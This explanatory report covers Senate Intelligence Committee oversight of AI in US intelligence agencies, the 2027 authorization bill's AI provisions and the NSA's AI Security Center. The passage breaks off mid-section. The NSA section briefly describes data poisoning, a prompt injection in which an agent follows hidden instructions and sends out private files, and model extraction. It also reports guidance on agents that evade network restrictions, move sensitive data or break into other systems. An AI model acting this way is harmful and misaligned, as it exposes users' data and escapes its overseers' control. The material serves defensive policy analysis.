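# The Senate Intelligence Committee's oversight of AI in US intelligence agencies, and the NSA's AI Security Center

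## How does the Senate Intelligence Committee oversee AI that is mostly secret?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies. Every year it writes a bill that authorizes their spending and sets rules for them. In recent years the committee has used that bill to push the agencies to adopt AI and to set conditions on its use. Most of what the agencies do with AI is secret, and so are many of the committee's instructions about it. Outsiders can read the unclassified text of the bills, the committee's reports on them and some press releases, and they can watch the occasional public hearing.

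### The agencies and the committee

Eighteen agencies and offices make up the US intelligence community. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and analyzes what the whole community collects. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and other signals. It also helps protect national security systems, which are government computer systems used for classified, military or intelligence work. Since 2023, the NSA has also run a center for AI security. Other members of the community are part of the armed forces or departments such as Treasury, Energy and State.

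The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), supported by an office called ODNI, coordinates all the intelligence agencies. Most of the agencies also answer to the head of a department, so the DNI has less command over them than the title suggests. In many of its orders, the committee therefore directs the DNI to act "in coordination with" someone else, often the Secretary of Defense.

The Senate created the committee in May 1976, after Senator Frank Church led an investigation into abuses by the intelligence agencies. It now has 17 members: nine Republicans, seven Democrats and an independent who sits with the Democrats. Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, is chairman, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, is vice chairman. The House of Representatives has its own intelligence committee.

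### The annual bill and its classified annex

The Intelligence Authorization Act is the committee's strongest tool because it is law. It authorizes the agencies' spending and sets conditions on it, while separate appropriations bills provide the money. The committee's version is a starting point for negotiations with the House committee, which writes its own. Congress has recently passed the merged bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. It did so for 2025, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's list of laws, and again for 2026.

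Negotiations over a bill can weaken a requirement or move it out of the statute. The committee's 2026 bill would have required every agency to survey its staff each year on whether analysis was objective, and to send the survey to Congress, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The two intelligence committees describe the final section more narrowly, as requiring certain agencies to conduct a survey. Their demand to see the findings appears in the explanatory statement that accompanies the act, rather than in the act itself.

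The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which the committee negotiated with the House committee, is the best public guide to the legal force of each oversight tool. It describes a classified annex in two parts. The first, a Schedule of Authorizations, sets spending levels and "has the status of law" because the act incorporates it. The second explains the scope and intent of the two committees' decisions, and the committees do not claim the status of law for it.

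Few people can read the annex. The committee sends its version to the president and to the appropriations committees of both chambers, and any senator may consult it under the committee's rules. If the annex doubled an agency's AI budget or cut off money for an AI program, the public could not know. The law requires the DNI to publish the total request for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives that total as $81.9 billion. The committee omitted the usual estimate of the bill's costs because it considered one impractical, and asked the Congressional Budget Office to estimate costs only for the unclassified provisions.

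### Directions, reports and briefings

A committee report explains the bill section by section, then lists the committee's orders under the heading "Committee Comments and Direction." The Senate does not vote on the text of a report, so an order that appears only there is not a statute. The Senate Intelligence Committee and its House counterpart gave such orders more weight in the 2026 statement. They incorporated all the direction in both committees' reports and wrote that the executive branch "shall comply with" it. They also gave the statement the same effect as one from a formal House-Senate conference. The direction is therefore a firm command about how to carry out the law, but it still ranks below a statute. An agency that ignored it would probably face more risk from the next year's bill than from a court.

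The wording of the 2026 statement's AI passages also affects how binding they are. In one passage, the two committees give an order. They "direct" the intelligence community's chief information officer to work with Defense Department officials when looking for AI systems that several agencies could reuse. Two other passages are not orders. The committees are "of the view" that agencies should test their AI in real-world conditions, and it is their "sense" that agencies should seek to evaluate a system's training data before adopting it.

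The committee sometimes makes the same demand in both a bill and its report. Section 709 of the 2027 bill would require the DNI to analyze the risks of an AI-related export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses it. The report repeats this demand and extends it to AI agreements with foreign governments. If negotiators dropped Section 709, the demand in the report could still apply, provided that the next explanatory statement adopted report directions as the last one did.

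Most of these orders are requests for information. The 2027 bill has eleven sections on AI, six of which would require a report or analysis for Congress, according to the committee's summary. One would require the DNI to describe novel uses of AI before an agency deployed them. The 2026 statement set deadlines of 30 to 270 days for many reports and briefings, on subjects from drones near the border to mobile systems that carry classified messages.

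The committee can follow a request for information with a proposed requirement. In the statement accompanying the 2026 act, the two committees asked for a study of whether agencies could do all their intelligence budget work on secure systems, and at what cost. Section 803 of the committee's 2027 bill would require agencies to use such systems.

However, agencies do not always meet a legal duty to report or act. The 2025 act required the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later the group did not exist. The Senate and House intelligence committees wrote that the intelligence community had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries" about it, though they acknowledged that other work in the executive branch might serve some of the same purposes. The 2026 act repeated the order and added deadlines, requiring the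 group to be established within 30 days of enactment and both committees to be briefed within 60. Counting from December 18, 2025, the date the Senate Intelligence Committee lists for the act, those deadlines fell in mid-January and mid-February 2026.

This is a single case, and it does not involve AI. But two of the most senior national security officials let a statutory requirement lapse, and that is the strongest kind of requirement the committee can write. The AI provisions of the 2027 bill rely heavily on the same sort of requirement, often imposed on the same DNI.

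Reports that do arrive can be unreliable. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found significant reliability problems in the data that ODNI collects on security clearances. The Senate Intelligence Committee shares that concern and also complains that military and intelligence space programs with tightly restricted access sit in separate compartments, in ways that "impede oversight." Both complaints come from senators and staff who hold clearances and still do not always get complete information, though neither complaint is about AI.

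### Nominations and open hearings

The Senate must approve the president's nominees for the top intelligence posts, and the committee questions them first. Senators can use the hearing to get commitments from nominees, including on AI. These commitments are not legally binding, and the Senate loses most of its leverage once the nominee takes office. The president can also affect the timing of confirmations. According to AP's *Trump delays his own national intelligence nominee, fueling tension with fellow Republicans* (2026), President Trump derailed the confirmation of his own nominee for DNI on June 17, 2026, and disrupted Senate efforts to renew a surveillance program.

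The 2027 bill would end Senate confirmation for several posts. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the committee, lists them in the minority views printed with its report: the general counsels of the CIA and ODNI, and the directors of the National Counterterrorism Center and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. In the same report, the committee tells the counterintelligence center's director and a senior FBI official to draw up a joint strategy for warning AI companies and researchers about foreign spying and sabotage. Under the bill, the director would no longer face a confirmation hearing where senators could ask about this work.

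The committee rarely holds open hearings on AI, but it held one in September 2023. These hearings place no legal duty on any agency, and witnesses cannot discuss classified programs in them, so they serve to air general issues and put senators' concerns on the record.

### The 2027 bill in committee

On May 20, 2026, the committee met to amend and vote on its 2027 bill, S. 4615, in what Congress calls a markup. Cotton and Warner jointly proposed the starting text, including the annex. The members adopted 22 amendments as a single block by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. The committee's August 5 report does not list the amendments' subjects.

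Wyden then offered two amendments to the public text, one on whistleblowers and another that would have barred intelligence contractors from collecting and selling certain location data. Both failed 8 to 9, with every Republican opposed.

A third dispute concerned two amendments Wyden had filed to the annex, which Cotton ruled had missed the committee's deadline. Wyden appealed to the full committee, Cotton moved to set the appeal aside, and the Republicans carried that motion 9 to 8. The committee then approved the bill 14 to 3. Wyden and two other Democrats, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Jon Ossoff of Georgia, voted no.

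In his minority views, Wyden calls the bill "a dramatic retreat" from years of congressional oversight. Besides the lost confirmation votes, he objects that it omits the previous year's location-data rule and whistleblower protections that earlier committee bills had contained, in some cases for five years. His sharpest complaint is that the majority refused to vote on his amendments to the annex or let him discuss the activities behind them, though he says he submitted the amendments five days before the markup. In more than 25 years on the committee, he could recall no other amendment to the annex that it had refused to consider, "regardless of when it was submitted." Heinrich joined him in a short statement objecting to both the process and the activities. Ossoff published no explanation with the report.

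The subject of those two amendments is secret. Nothing in the public record connects them to AI.

The majority's published reason is the missed deadline. The report does not give the date, so outsiders cannot tell how late the amendments were. Wyden does not claim to have met the deadline, but argues that lateness had never before been a reason to block debate on the annex. All eight minority members, including Warner, sided with him on the appeal, but five of them later voted for the bill.

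In a joint press release, Cotton and Warner present the bill as enhancing congressional oversight of the intelligence community, and Warner singles out its provisions on AI (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). Some of its provisions support this claim. Besides the AI reports, the bill would require agencies to notify the intelligence committees of certain declassifications and of any criminal referral of a current or former intelligence employee. Even Wyden welcomes a section that would give whistleblowers security guidance within seven days when they plan to approach the committees.

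The two sides are largely talking about different things. The bill would bring the committee more information from the agencies, but it would also give up some of the Senate's power over appointments. During the markup, a member was also denied a debate on secret activities that the annex supports. For classified uses of AI, the loss of that debate could matter more than the loss of appointment power, because such debates happen only in closed session and no outside group can take one up if the committee cuts it short.

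### Where the 2027 bill stands

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own 2027 bill on July 20, 2026. Like the Senate bill, it would enlarge the role of the NSA's center and have the government share more information about threats to AI. The House committee says the bill would also greatly increase funding for access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The committee's summary of the bill does not mention the use of AI in lethal targeting, which the Senate bill covers in two sections. The House bill would also prohibit agencies from concealing financial information from the two intelligence committees.

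By early September, S. 4615 had not advanced beyond the committee's August report, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US SB4615*. Its most likely route into law was the defense bill, which Senate Democrats blocked on July 14 over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. *FY2027 NDAA*, a Congressional Research Service status report, records that the House passed its version of the defense bill eight days later by only 216 votes to 212.

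On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step toward a year-end package that would combine the defense bill with stopgap funding for the government. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Thune thought the defense bill was ready to pass and that the text of a deal could appear within days. They do not mention the intelligence bill, and without a text it was unclear whether the package would include it. If the 2027 intelligence bill has not become law when a new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it lapses, and the committee would have to introduce its AI provisions again.

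## What rules govern the agencies' use of AI, and what would the committee add?

The executive branch wrote most of the rules that govern intelligence agencies' use of AI, and Congress has put a few into law. The committee's 2027 bill would add rules on lethal targeting, AI systems that act by themselves, and telling Congress about new uses.

### The 2020 principles and framework

The oldest of these rules date from July 23, 2020, when ODNI published six ethics principles and a longer framework for applying them. John Ratcliffe, then the DNI, had recently approved both, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). In the principles, which also appear on the Intelligence Community website, the agencies commit to the following:

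- Respect the law and act with integrity: respect human dignity, rights and freedoms, and follow the laws and policies that protect privacy and civil liberties.
- Transparent and accountable: give the public and the users of intelligence "appropriate transparency" about AI, and establish who is responsible for its results.
- Objective and equitable: look for bias and reduce it.
- Human-centered development and use: apply human judgment, especially where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights.
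- Secure and resilient: make systems reliable and accurate, and protect them from hostile interference.
- Informed by science and technology: draw on research from inside and outside government.

The framework turns these commitments into questions for people who are deciding whether to buy, build or use an AI system. A project team starts with its goal and asks whether it needs AI at all, or whether another method would carry less risk. To apply the principle on human judgment, the team asks where in the process a person should check the system's output. It also asks what legal limits apply to the data, where bias is likely to come from, how to test the system, and who will review it once it is in use.

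Neither document sets penalties, requires review from outside the intelligence community, or makes agencies report publicly on their AI. The original Intelligence Community text describes the principles as "general norms" that do not modify or supersede laws, executive orders or policies. Each agency can therefore decide how much transparency is appropriate.

### What still applies in 2026

The principles and the framework probably both still apply. In November 2026 the Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page listed them under new names, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence." President Trump had ordered that change on September 29, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). But the listing is weak evidence that they still apply, because the page also lists a 2024 framework that Trump appears to have rescinded in June.

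Section 6702 of the 2023 Intelligence Authorization Act requires the DNI to maintain policies on how agencies buy, build, use and share AI. Those policies must follow ODNI's AI ethics guidance, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. The ethics principles therefore have some legal weight, although ODNI wrote them and could presumably revise them. Guidance under Section 6702 also covers the inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI. The committee's 2027 bill relies on these inventories to define which uses are new.

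The main current directive is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, 2026. It orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and use commercial and open-source systems from many suppliers. Agencies must ensure that their systems are reliable and controllable, and that no company can disable or materially change them without the government's knowledge and approval. They may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting these obligations.

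The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with "associated guidance." The new memorandum does not name the 2024 framework, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it because Biden's memorandum called for it. The framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others, which it called high-impact.

Trump's memorandum says that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy." EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new policy "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum's text partly supports this objection, because its ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the laws that already forbid it. The 2024 framework went further by naming particular uses.

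New safeguards may have replaced the old ones. The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a policy for AI in national security systems. The policy was to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other government systems. A classified annex was due by the same date. The memorandum does not require officials to publish the policy, so outsiders may be unable to compare it with the framework.

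In November 2024 ODNI disclosed interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The guidance refers to the 2024 framework, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*. It is still on the intelligence community's website, but it may need revision because NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring all relevant policies into line with the new memorandum.

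### Who is responsible for AI across the community

By law, the DNI sets AI policy for the intelligence community. The community's chief AI officer post is based on an ODNI directive, which is weaker than a law. The Senate bill would give this officer several duties without establishing the post in law, which the House bill would do.

The directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dates from January 17, 2025, three days before Biden left office. It makes the agencies' chief AI officers responsible for coordinating AI work, including purchasing, staffing and money. They report to the intelligence community's chief AI officer on request and sit on a council that this officer chairs, according to ODNI. The Trump administration made technical amendments to it to reflect the repeal of an earlier order on diversity and inclusion. ODNI still listed the directive in April 2026, and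 NSPM-11 does not mention it, so it probably remains in force.

Avril Haines, Biden's DNI, designated a chief AI officer, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that it is unclear whether anyone holds the post now. The House bill would place the officer inside ODNI as the DNI's chief adviser on AI. If negotiators kept the Senate's duties for the officer but dropped the House provision, Congress would give legal duties to an official whose post the DNI could abolish by changing a directive.

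The Senate Intelligence Committee report assigns the chief AI officer a review of how AI agents get access to information, but the bill, whose text would prevail, gives that job to the DNI.

### What the 2027 bill would add

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is not yet law. Seven of its eleven AI sections concern the agencies' own use of AI. The others deal with the NSA's work on AI security and with exports.

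Five of the seven sections match amendments by one member, Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly. In his press release, *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, he takes credit for the provisions on targeting, labels, novel uses and research. He argues that Congress has a responsibility to understand how agencies use AI and to build in safeguards "before problems arise." He wants labels to prompt people to check AI output again where appropriate, and research to find risks before adversaries can exploit them.

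#### Lethal targeting

Intelligence agencies help the military choose targets by identifying places of interest, studying people's daily movements and estimating harm to civilians. Section 702 would give the DNI 60 days from enactment to review the policies on using AI in this work, and 90 days to review the workflows. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the community's most authoritative assessments, would study how frontier AI models could introduce bias or errors into targeting intelligence, and how to catch them.

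The DNI would report to the intelligence committees within 180 days. The report would identify each AI tool, its tasks, how much autonomy it has, and whether a person must review its output before the agency sends it on. It would also cover whether users know a tool's limits, such as when its training data ends.

Section 702 would not require human review or ban any use of AI. The DNI would change policies only as the DNI "considers appropriate." The section covers intelligence rather than weapons. The Defense Department has a separate directive on autonomy in weapon systems, and NSPM-11 ordered the department to update that directive by September 3.

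Section 706 would give the DNI 60 days to set a policy requiring labels on AI output that agencies use to develop intelligence for lethal targeting. Each label would identify the system, what it did and someone who can answer questions about it. The bill sets a deadline for the policy but not for agencies to start applying the labels.

Senators would require labels only for targeting, but Section 703 would have the chief AI officer study whether agencies should mark all intelligence that AI has generated or materially changed.

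#### AI agents, testing and incidents

Section 703 would also add the bill's main rules on agentic AI systems, which choose actions to pursue an objective and can carry them out directly on information systems, data or outside services. A system that only gives a person information or advice would not count as agentic.

AI agents pose a problem for agencies that control access through security clearances. The DNI would have to review within a year whether existing identity and access systems can handle agents. The review would consider how a person's access rights pass to an agent, and whether agencies can trace everything the agent does to the cleared person it acts for.

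No department outside the intelligence community could get intelligence data for use in an AI agent until the DNI finished the review. The restriction has no waiver and would continue past the one-year deadline if the review ran late. This gives the DNI an unusually strong reason to finish on time, although a delay would mainly hurt other departments. The restriction could also complicate NSPM-11, which orders intelligence, defense and energy officials to start sharing AI data and models across secure networks.

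The agencies' own agents would face no such pause. After the review, the DNI would issue guidance for them, with no deadline. The bill lists controls that the DNI must consider:

- logs of an agent's actions and the inputs behind them
- ways to reverse unauthorized actions
- continuous monitoring for unexpected behavior
- records of which systems and data an agent can reach

The DNI would not have to adopt any of them.

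The chief AI officer would also have to review the tests and benchmarks that agencies use and ensure that they keep up with the systems' capabilities, again with no deadline. Within 180 days, the officer would set up a process for tracking incidents, in coordination with the national manager for national security systems. Trump designated the NSA director as national manager in a June policy (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

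The bill defines incidents in computer security terms, as compromises to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Stealing a model or tampering with its data would clearly qualify. If an AI system misread a satellite image without any breach, the mistake might not qualify, even if it had worse consequences.

#### Reports on novel uses

Section 705 would require the DNI to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI that an agency is considering for the coming year. A use would be novel in any of three cases:

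- the capability has not previously appeared in the agency's inventory of AI uses
- the use would break a restriction in that inventory
- executive-branch policy treats the use as high-impact

The DNI would send the first report within 90 days and another every 180 days until the section expires on October 1, 2032. Each report would cover the proposed use, its risks and advantages, any safeguards, the tests done and those still needed, and any expected increase in cost.

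The definition gives the agencies much discretion because they compile the inventories, and an entry as broad as "document analysis" could make later uses seem already listed. Some of these uses should still fall into the high-impact category, but the executive branch defines that too. For intelligence systems, what counts as high-impact may now depend on the policy that was due in September.

#### Research on escalation and hostile AI

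Sections 707 and 708 would give two research projects to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the agencies. Both projects depend on Congress funding them.

One study would examine how the agencies' AI could cause an unintended confrontation. Researchers would look at analysis that ignores alternative explanations, automated reading of images or intercepted signals, mistakes in telling civilians from authorized targets, and decisions made too quickly for independent checks. They would then simulate some of these scenarios to see where miscalculation is most likely.

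The other would examine what happens when a hostile AI system interacts with the agencies' own. IARPA could test this with frontier models in isolated environments. The bill addresses threats from criminals as well as foreign states, since commercial AI tools can now find weaknesses in software and help plan attacks.

The work would have to begin within 90 days, and IARPA would have to brief the intelligence committees by day 180. Starting on the last permitted day would leave about three months to produce findings.

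#### Models that produce sexual abuse imagery

Section 711 would bar certain AI models from national security systems that intelligence agencies or their contractors operate. It covers models that a federal court has found to have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers models that fail the relevant part of a federal risk standard for generative AI. In each case, the head of an intelligence agency or a deputy would have to confirm the finding. Agencies would then have 180 days to remove the model.

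An agency could keep a model by adding safeguards, and it could give the model's supplier a chance to fix the problem. The agency's head would have to certify to the DNI that the safeguards work. But the certification covers only imagery of children, though the ban and the safeguards also cover imagery of adults.

The head of an agency could also waive the ban for national security or research reasons. No one outside the agency would have to approve the waiver, and the bill sets no date for it to end. The agency would have to notify the intelligence committees within seven days, giving its reasons, the estimated cost and a plan for adding safeguards.

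### An example: an AI agent that proposes targets

If the committee's bill became law unchanged, the ethics principles, section 6702 and the current directives would still apply to an intelligence agency that wanted an AI agent to search its files and help propose targets for military strikes. The bill's new requirements would take effect in stages.

| Time after enactment | New requirement |
|---|---|
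| Immediately | Departments outside the intelligence community cannot get intelligence data for use in AI agents |
| Day 60 | The DNI has reviewed targeting policies and set a labeling policy |
| Day 90 | The DNI has reviewed targeting workflows and sent the first report on novel uses |
| Day 180 | The DNI has sent the targeting report, and the chief AI officer has set up incident tracking |
| Day 270 | The DNI has sent the second report on novel uses |
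| One year | The DNI has finished the review of agents' access to information; guidance follows, with no deadline |

The agency would first have to decide whether the tool is an agent under the law. The tool runs searches by itself, which suggests that it is, but the agency might argue that it only gives advice because its final product is a list of suggestions for a person to consider. The answer matters most to organizations outside the intelligence community. A military command outside the community, for example, would have to wait for the DNI's review before feeding the same files into its own agent. The intelligence agency could go ahead at once, possibly a year or more before the guidance on agents existed.

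The tool would count as novel if the capability was missing from the agency's inventory, or if the inventory listed the tool for research but barred its use in targeting. If the agency was already considering the tool when the DNI prepared the first report, the intelligence committees should learn of it by day 90. They could object or ask questions, but the bill would not make the agency wait for an answer.

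The agency could start using a tool it thought of later without giving advance notice. If it thought of the tool on day 100 and began using it on day 200, no report would be due in between. The day 270 report might not mention the tool either, since the bill covers uses an agency "is considering," not those it has already begun.

The public would not see these reports, because the bill requires all of them to be classified. The DNI would, however, have to write the targeting report in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. The committee could then publish the main text, but the bill does not require it to, and the DNI could put the details of this tool in the annex.

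By then, the agency's target proposals should carry labels, which Kelly describes as visible to all users, including military personnel. The bill is narrower, requiring a label to stay visible to anyone who later handles the material "on a system of the intelligence community," including a military officer who logs in to one. If the agency sent the proposal to a military command's own network, the label would not have to stay visible there, and the officer deciding whether to strike might not know that AI had helped choose the target.

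## What does the NSA's AI Security Center do, and what does the committee want from it?

The NSA's AI Security Center works to protect AI systems from theft and sabotage. Its public work is mostly advice for the government, defense contractors and other organizations that build or use AI. The committee's 2027 bill, which is not yet law, would have the center share secret intelligence with AI companies and let outside researchers test models, including some not yet released. The NSA now calls the center the Super Intelligence Security Center, but the law and the bill use the old name.

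### How the center began

General Paul Nakasone announced the center on September 28, 2023, near the end of his time as head of the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs US military operations in cyberspace. The center brought together the agency's existing AI security work, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. The NSA put it inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies on digital threats, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*.

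An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a news report that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *NSA AI Security Center*. Nakasone wanted the center to draw on foreign intelligence when writing best practices and methods for evaluating AI. The center would also help companies understand threats to their intellectual property, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*. Access to foreign intelligence is the center's main advantage over a private security firm. Intercepted messages might show, for example, which company's models a foreign spy service wants to steal.

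A year later Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, said the center was producing benefits. The Defense Department's account of his remarks, Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, gives no results to support this.

### What the NSA means by AI security

The agency's web page, the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." An attacker could cause each of these failures in a different way:

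- Learning: the attacker slips altered photographs into the data used to train an image-recognition system, which then learns to classify a certain military truck as civilian.
- Doing: the attacker hides instructions in a document. An AI agent reads the document, follows the instructions and sends out private files.
- Revealing: the attacker asks a model thousands of carefully chosen questions and uses the answers to recover confidential training data or build a copy of the model.

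Ordinary cybersecurity protects the computers and software around a model. The NSA also wants to protect the training data, the model itself and each stage of its development. A model could run on a well-defended network and still have learned something false from data that an attacker altered months earlier.

### What the center has published

The NSA has published guidance on AI security since 2023, usually with other agencies. The center led some of this work, while the NSA only joined other parts of it.

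| Date | Subject | Who released it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Developing AI systems securely | The NSA with British, US and other agencies |
| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems built by someone else | The NSA |
| May 2025 | Protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use | The center, as a joint document |
| December 2025 | Using AI in industrial control systems | The NSA joined US, Australian and other agencies |
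| October 2026 | Handling incidents in AI training and testing | The center joined other US agencies and partners |

The May 2025 guidance is the clearest case of the center taking the lead, because the NSA announced it as the center's own release. It advises organizations to track where their data comes from and to use digital signatures to detect tampering. Both measures could help against the altered photographs in the first example above.

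The December 2025 guidance is for operators of the equipment that runs power plants, water systems and factories. Under the guidance, operators should consider whether AI is worth the added risk and make sure people can oversee it. According to the announcement, the NSA joined an Australian agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, on the guidance.

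The October 2026 guidance covers AI agents that take significant actions their users did not intend. According to the NSA (2026), an agent might get around restrictions on its network access, move sensitive data or break into another system. The document gives ten practices to help organizations plan for, recognize, contain and report such incidents, especially those that occur during testing.

This takes the center beyond defending AI against human attackers, because an agent can cause such an incident without anyone tampering with it. The committee's bill limits incident tracking to security compromises, so the tracking might miss some of these cases.

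None of this guidance is binding. In October the agencies said they "strongly encourage" organizations to follow it, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many do. The NSA's web page on the center gives no staff numbers or budget, and any separate spending figure would probably be in the classified annex. The page does not describe any joint work with Cyber Command, though one general still leads both Cyber Command and the NSA.

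### How Congress put the center into law

The NSA created the center on its own authority, and Congress wrote it into law more than a year later. Section 6504 of the 2025 Intelligence Authorization Act required the NSA director to establish it within 90 days. Under the text, available in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, the center must develop guidance on countering attempts to manipulate AI systems or extract information about them. It must also promote secure ways of adopting AI among managers of national security systems and defense contractors. The director can add other functions.

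The act bars the NSA from closing the center until December 2027, three years after its enactment. At least six months before closing it, the director would have to send the intelligence committees a report explaining why.

Congress had considered a larger role for the center. A 2024 version of the bill would have had the center provide a research test-bed, and would have given qualified researchers access to companies' proprietary models, according to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024). Neither provision is in section 6504 as enacted.

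The 2026 act added a duty to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The act does not call this a playbook, but the required contents resemble one. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA must identify:

- weaknesses in advanced AI that states could use for theft or sabotage
- parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a rival state if it gained access to them
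- strategies for detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering

The NSA can work with companies and researchers on this guidance, and can give them computing resources. It must publish the result, but the act sets no deadline. The act also lets the NSA share the guidance "at unclassified or classified levels," so the agency could meet its duty with a classified document that most AI developers would never see.

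### What the 2027 bill would add

#### Sharing intelligence with AI companies

Section 701 would give the NSA 180 days to set up a three-year pilot program, run through the center, to share intelligence with AI companies. The program would cover foreign efforts to break into AI systems, sabotage them or copy a model's abilities by questioning it. It would also cover the misuse of American AI for propaganda, hacking, weapons design and surveillance.

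Suppose the NSA learned that a foreign spy service was using fake accounts to copy a company's model. The center could remove details that would expose its source, then share the intelligence with the company at a lower classification. It could also brief company employees who hold security clearances. The company could use the information only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity of this kind. It could not pass the warning to a company outside the program without the NSA's permission.

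The Senate Intelligence Committee describes the program as being for frontier AI developers, but the bill's definition also includes companies that deploy AI or run the infrastructure behind it. Participants must serve an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, so a frontier AI developer that serves neither would be excluded, even if foreign spies were targeting it. The definition also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen," an odd requirement for a company. The rest of the section refers to participants' employees, so the committee clearly means to include companies, but negotiators may need to fix the wording.

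The pilot could not set standards, requirements or best practices for developing or deploying AI. This should make companies more willing to take part, because the program could not become a regulator. If the center saw the same security failure at several companies, it could not use the pilot to set a common standard for fixing it, but it could still publish advice under its existing powers, as long as it protected the companies' information and its own sources.

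The bill has other provisions to encourage participation. The NSA could not exclude companies for their political views or choose participants in a way that gave one a competitive advantage over another. Information that companies gave the government would be exempt from public records laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets but make the program harder for outsiders to assess.

The NSA would have to report on the pilot to the intelligence committees 90 days before it ended. The main report would be unclassified and cover how well the sharing worked, who took part and whether the safeguards were adequate. The bill requires no earlier report, so Congress might not formally learn of problems in the first year until near the end of the third year.

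The committee directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to brief AI developers, infrastructure providers, and academic and nonprofit researchers, whether or not they work for the government. This would partly fill the gap in who gets warnings. The briefing topics largely match those in Section 701, in some places word for word. The committee says it has "repeatedly heard" that the government is not doing enough to engage leading AI companies and researchers on these risks. It also favors giving leading AI vendors and researchers faster security clearances or one-time access to classified information.

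This direction would reach more people than the pilot, but it sets no deadline and has less legal force because it appears only in the committee's report. The committee encourages the FBI and the counterintelligence center to use existing channels for sharing information, but does not explain how their work should fit with the NSA's. A company that served the Defense Department could get warnings about the same threat from them and from the NSA.

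#### A test-bed for outside researchers

Section 704 would revive the test-bed idea. The center would offer academic and private researchers a secure place to study AI security at a subsidized price, and other federal agencies could use it at cost. If a developer agreed, researchers could test its model before release.

Finding a weakness before release gives a developer the chance to fix it before attackers can use it. The NSA would use these tests to give developers guidance on threats to their models and ways that foreign governments might misuse them. Developers could decide whether to follow the guidance.

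The test-bed's value would depend heavily on which developers took part. A developer that expected bad results could keep its model out. The bill would let the NSA limit what researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified information or proprietary information about a model. This could still lead to disputes, since a developer might argue that a serious weakness in its model is proprietary.

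The section also has drafting problems. It requires the NSA, as far as practicable, to use resources provided under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and a later Trump order, reprinted by CounselStack, directed officials to review everything the government had done under it. Some of the resources could have survived, since revoking an order does not automatically end every program begun under it, but the bill names no replacement for any that ended. Section 704 also gives no amount for the subsidy.

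The section also does not fit the current law, because it would renumber the center's functions without accounting for the guidance that Congress added in the 2026 act. Two functions would have the same number, and the duty to write guidance against theft would refer to the rules for the test-bed. The committee probably reused an old draft, since its 2026 bill had a section with the same title, according to Congress.wiki. Negotiators could easily correct the numbering, but they would also need to decide what to replace the reference to Biden's order with.

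#### Deciding whether to disclose AI flaws

A government agency that discovers a flaw in software can tell the maker, which can then protect everyone who uses the product, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials from several agencies decide which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a policy dating from 2017.

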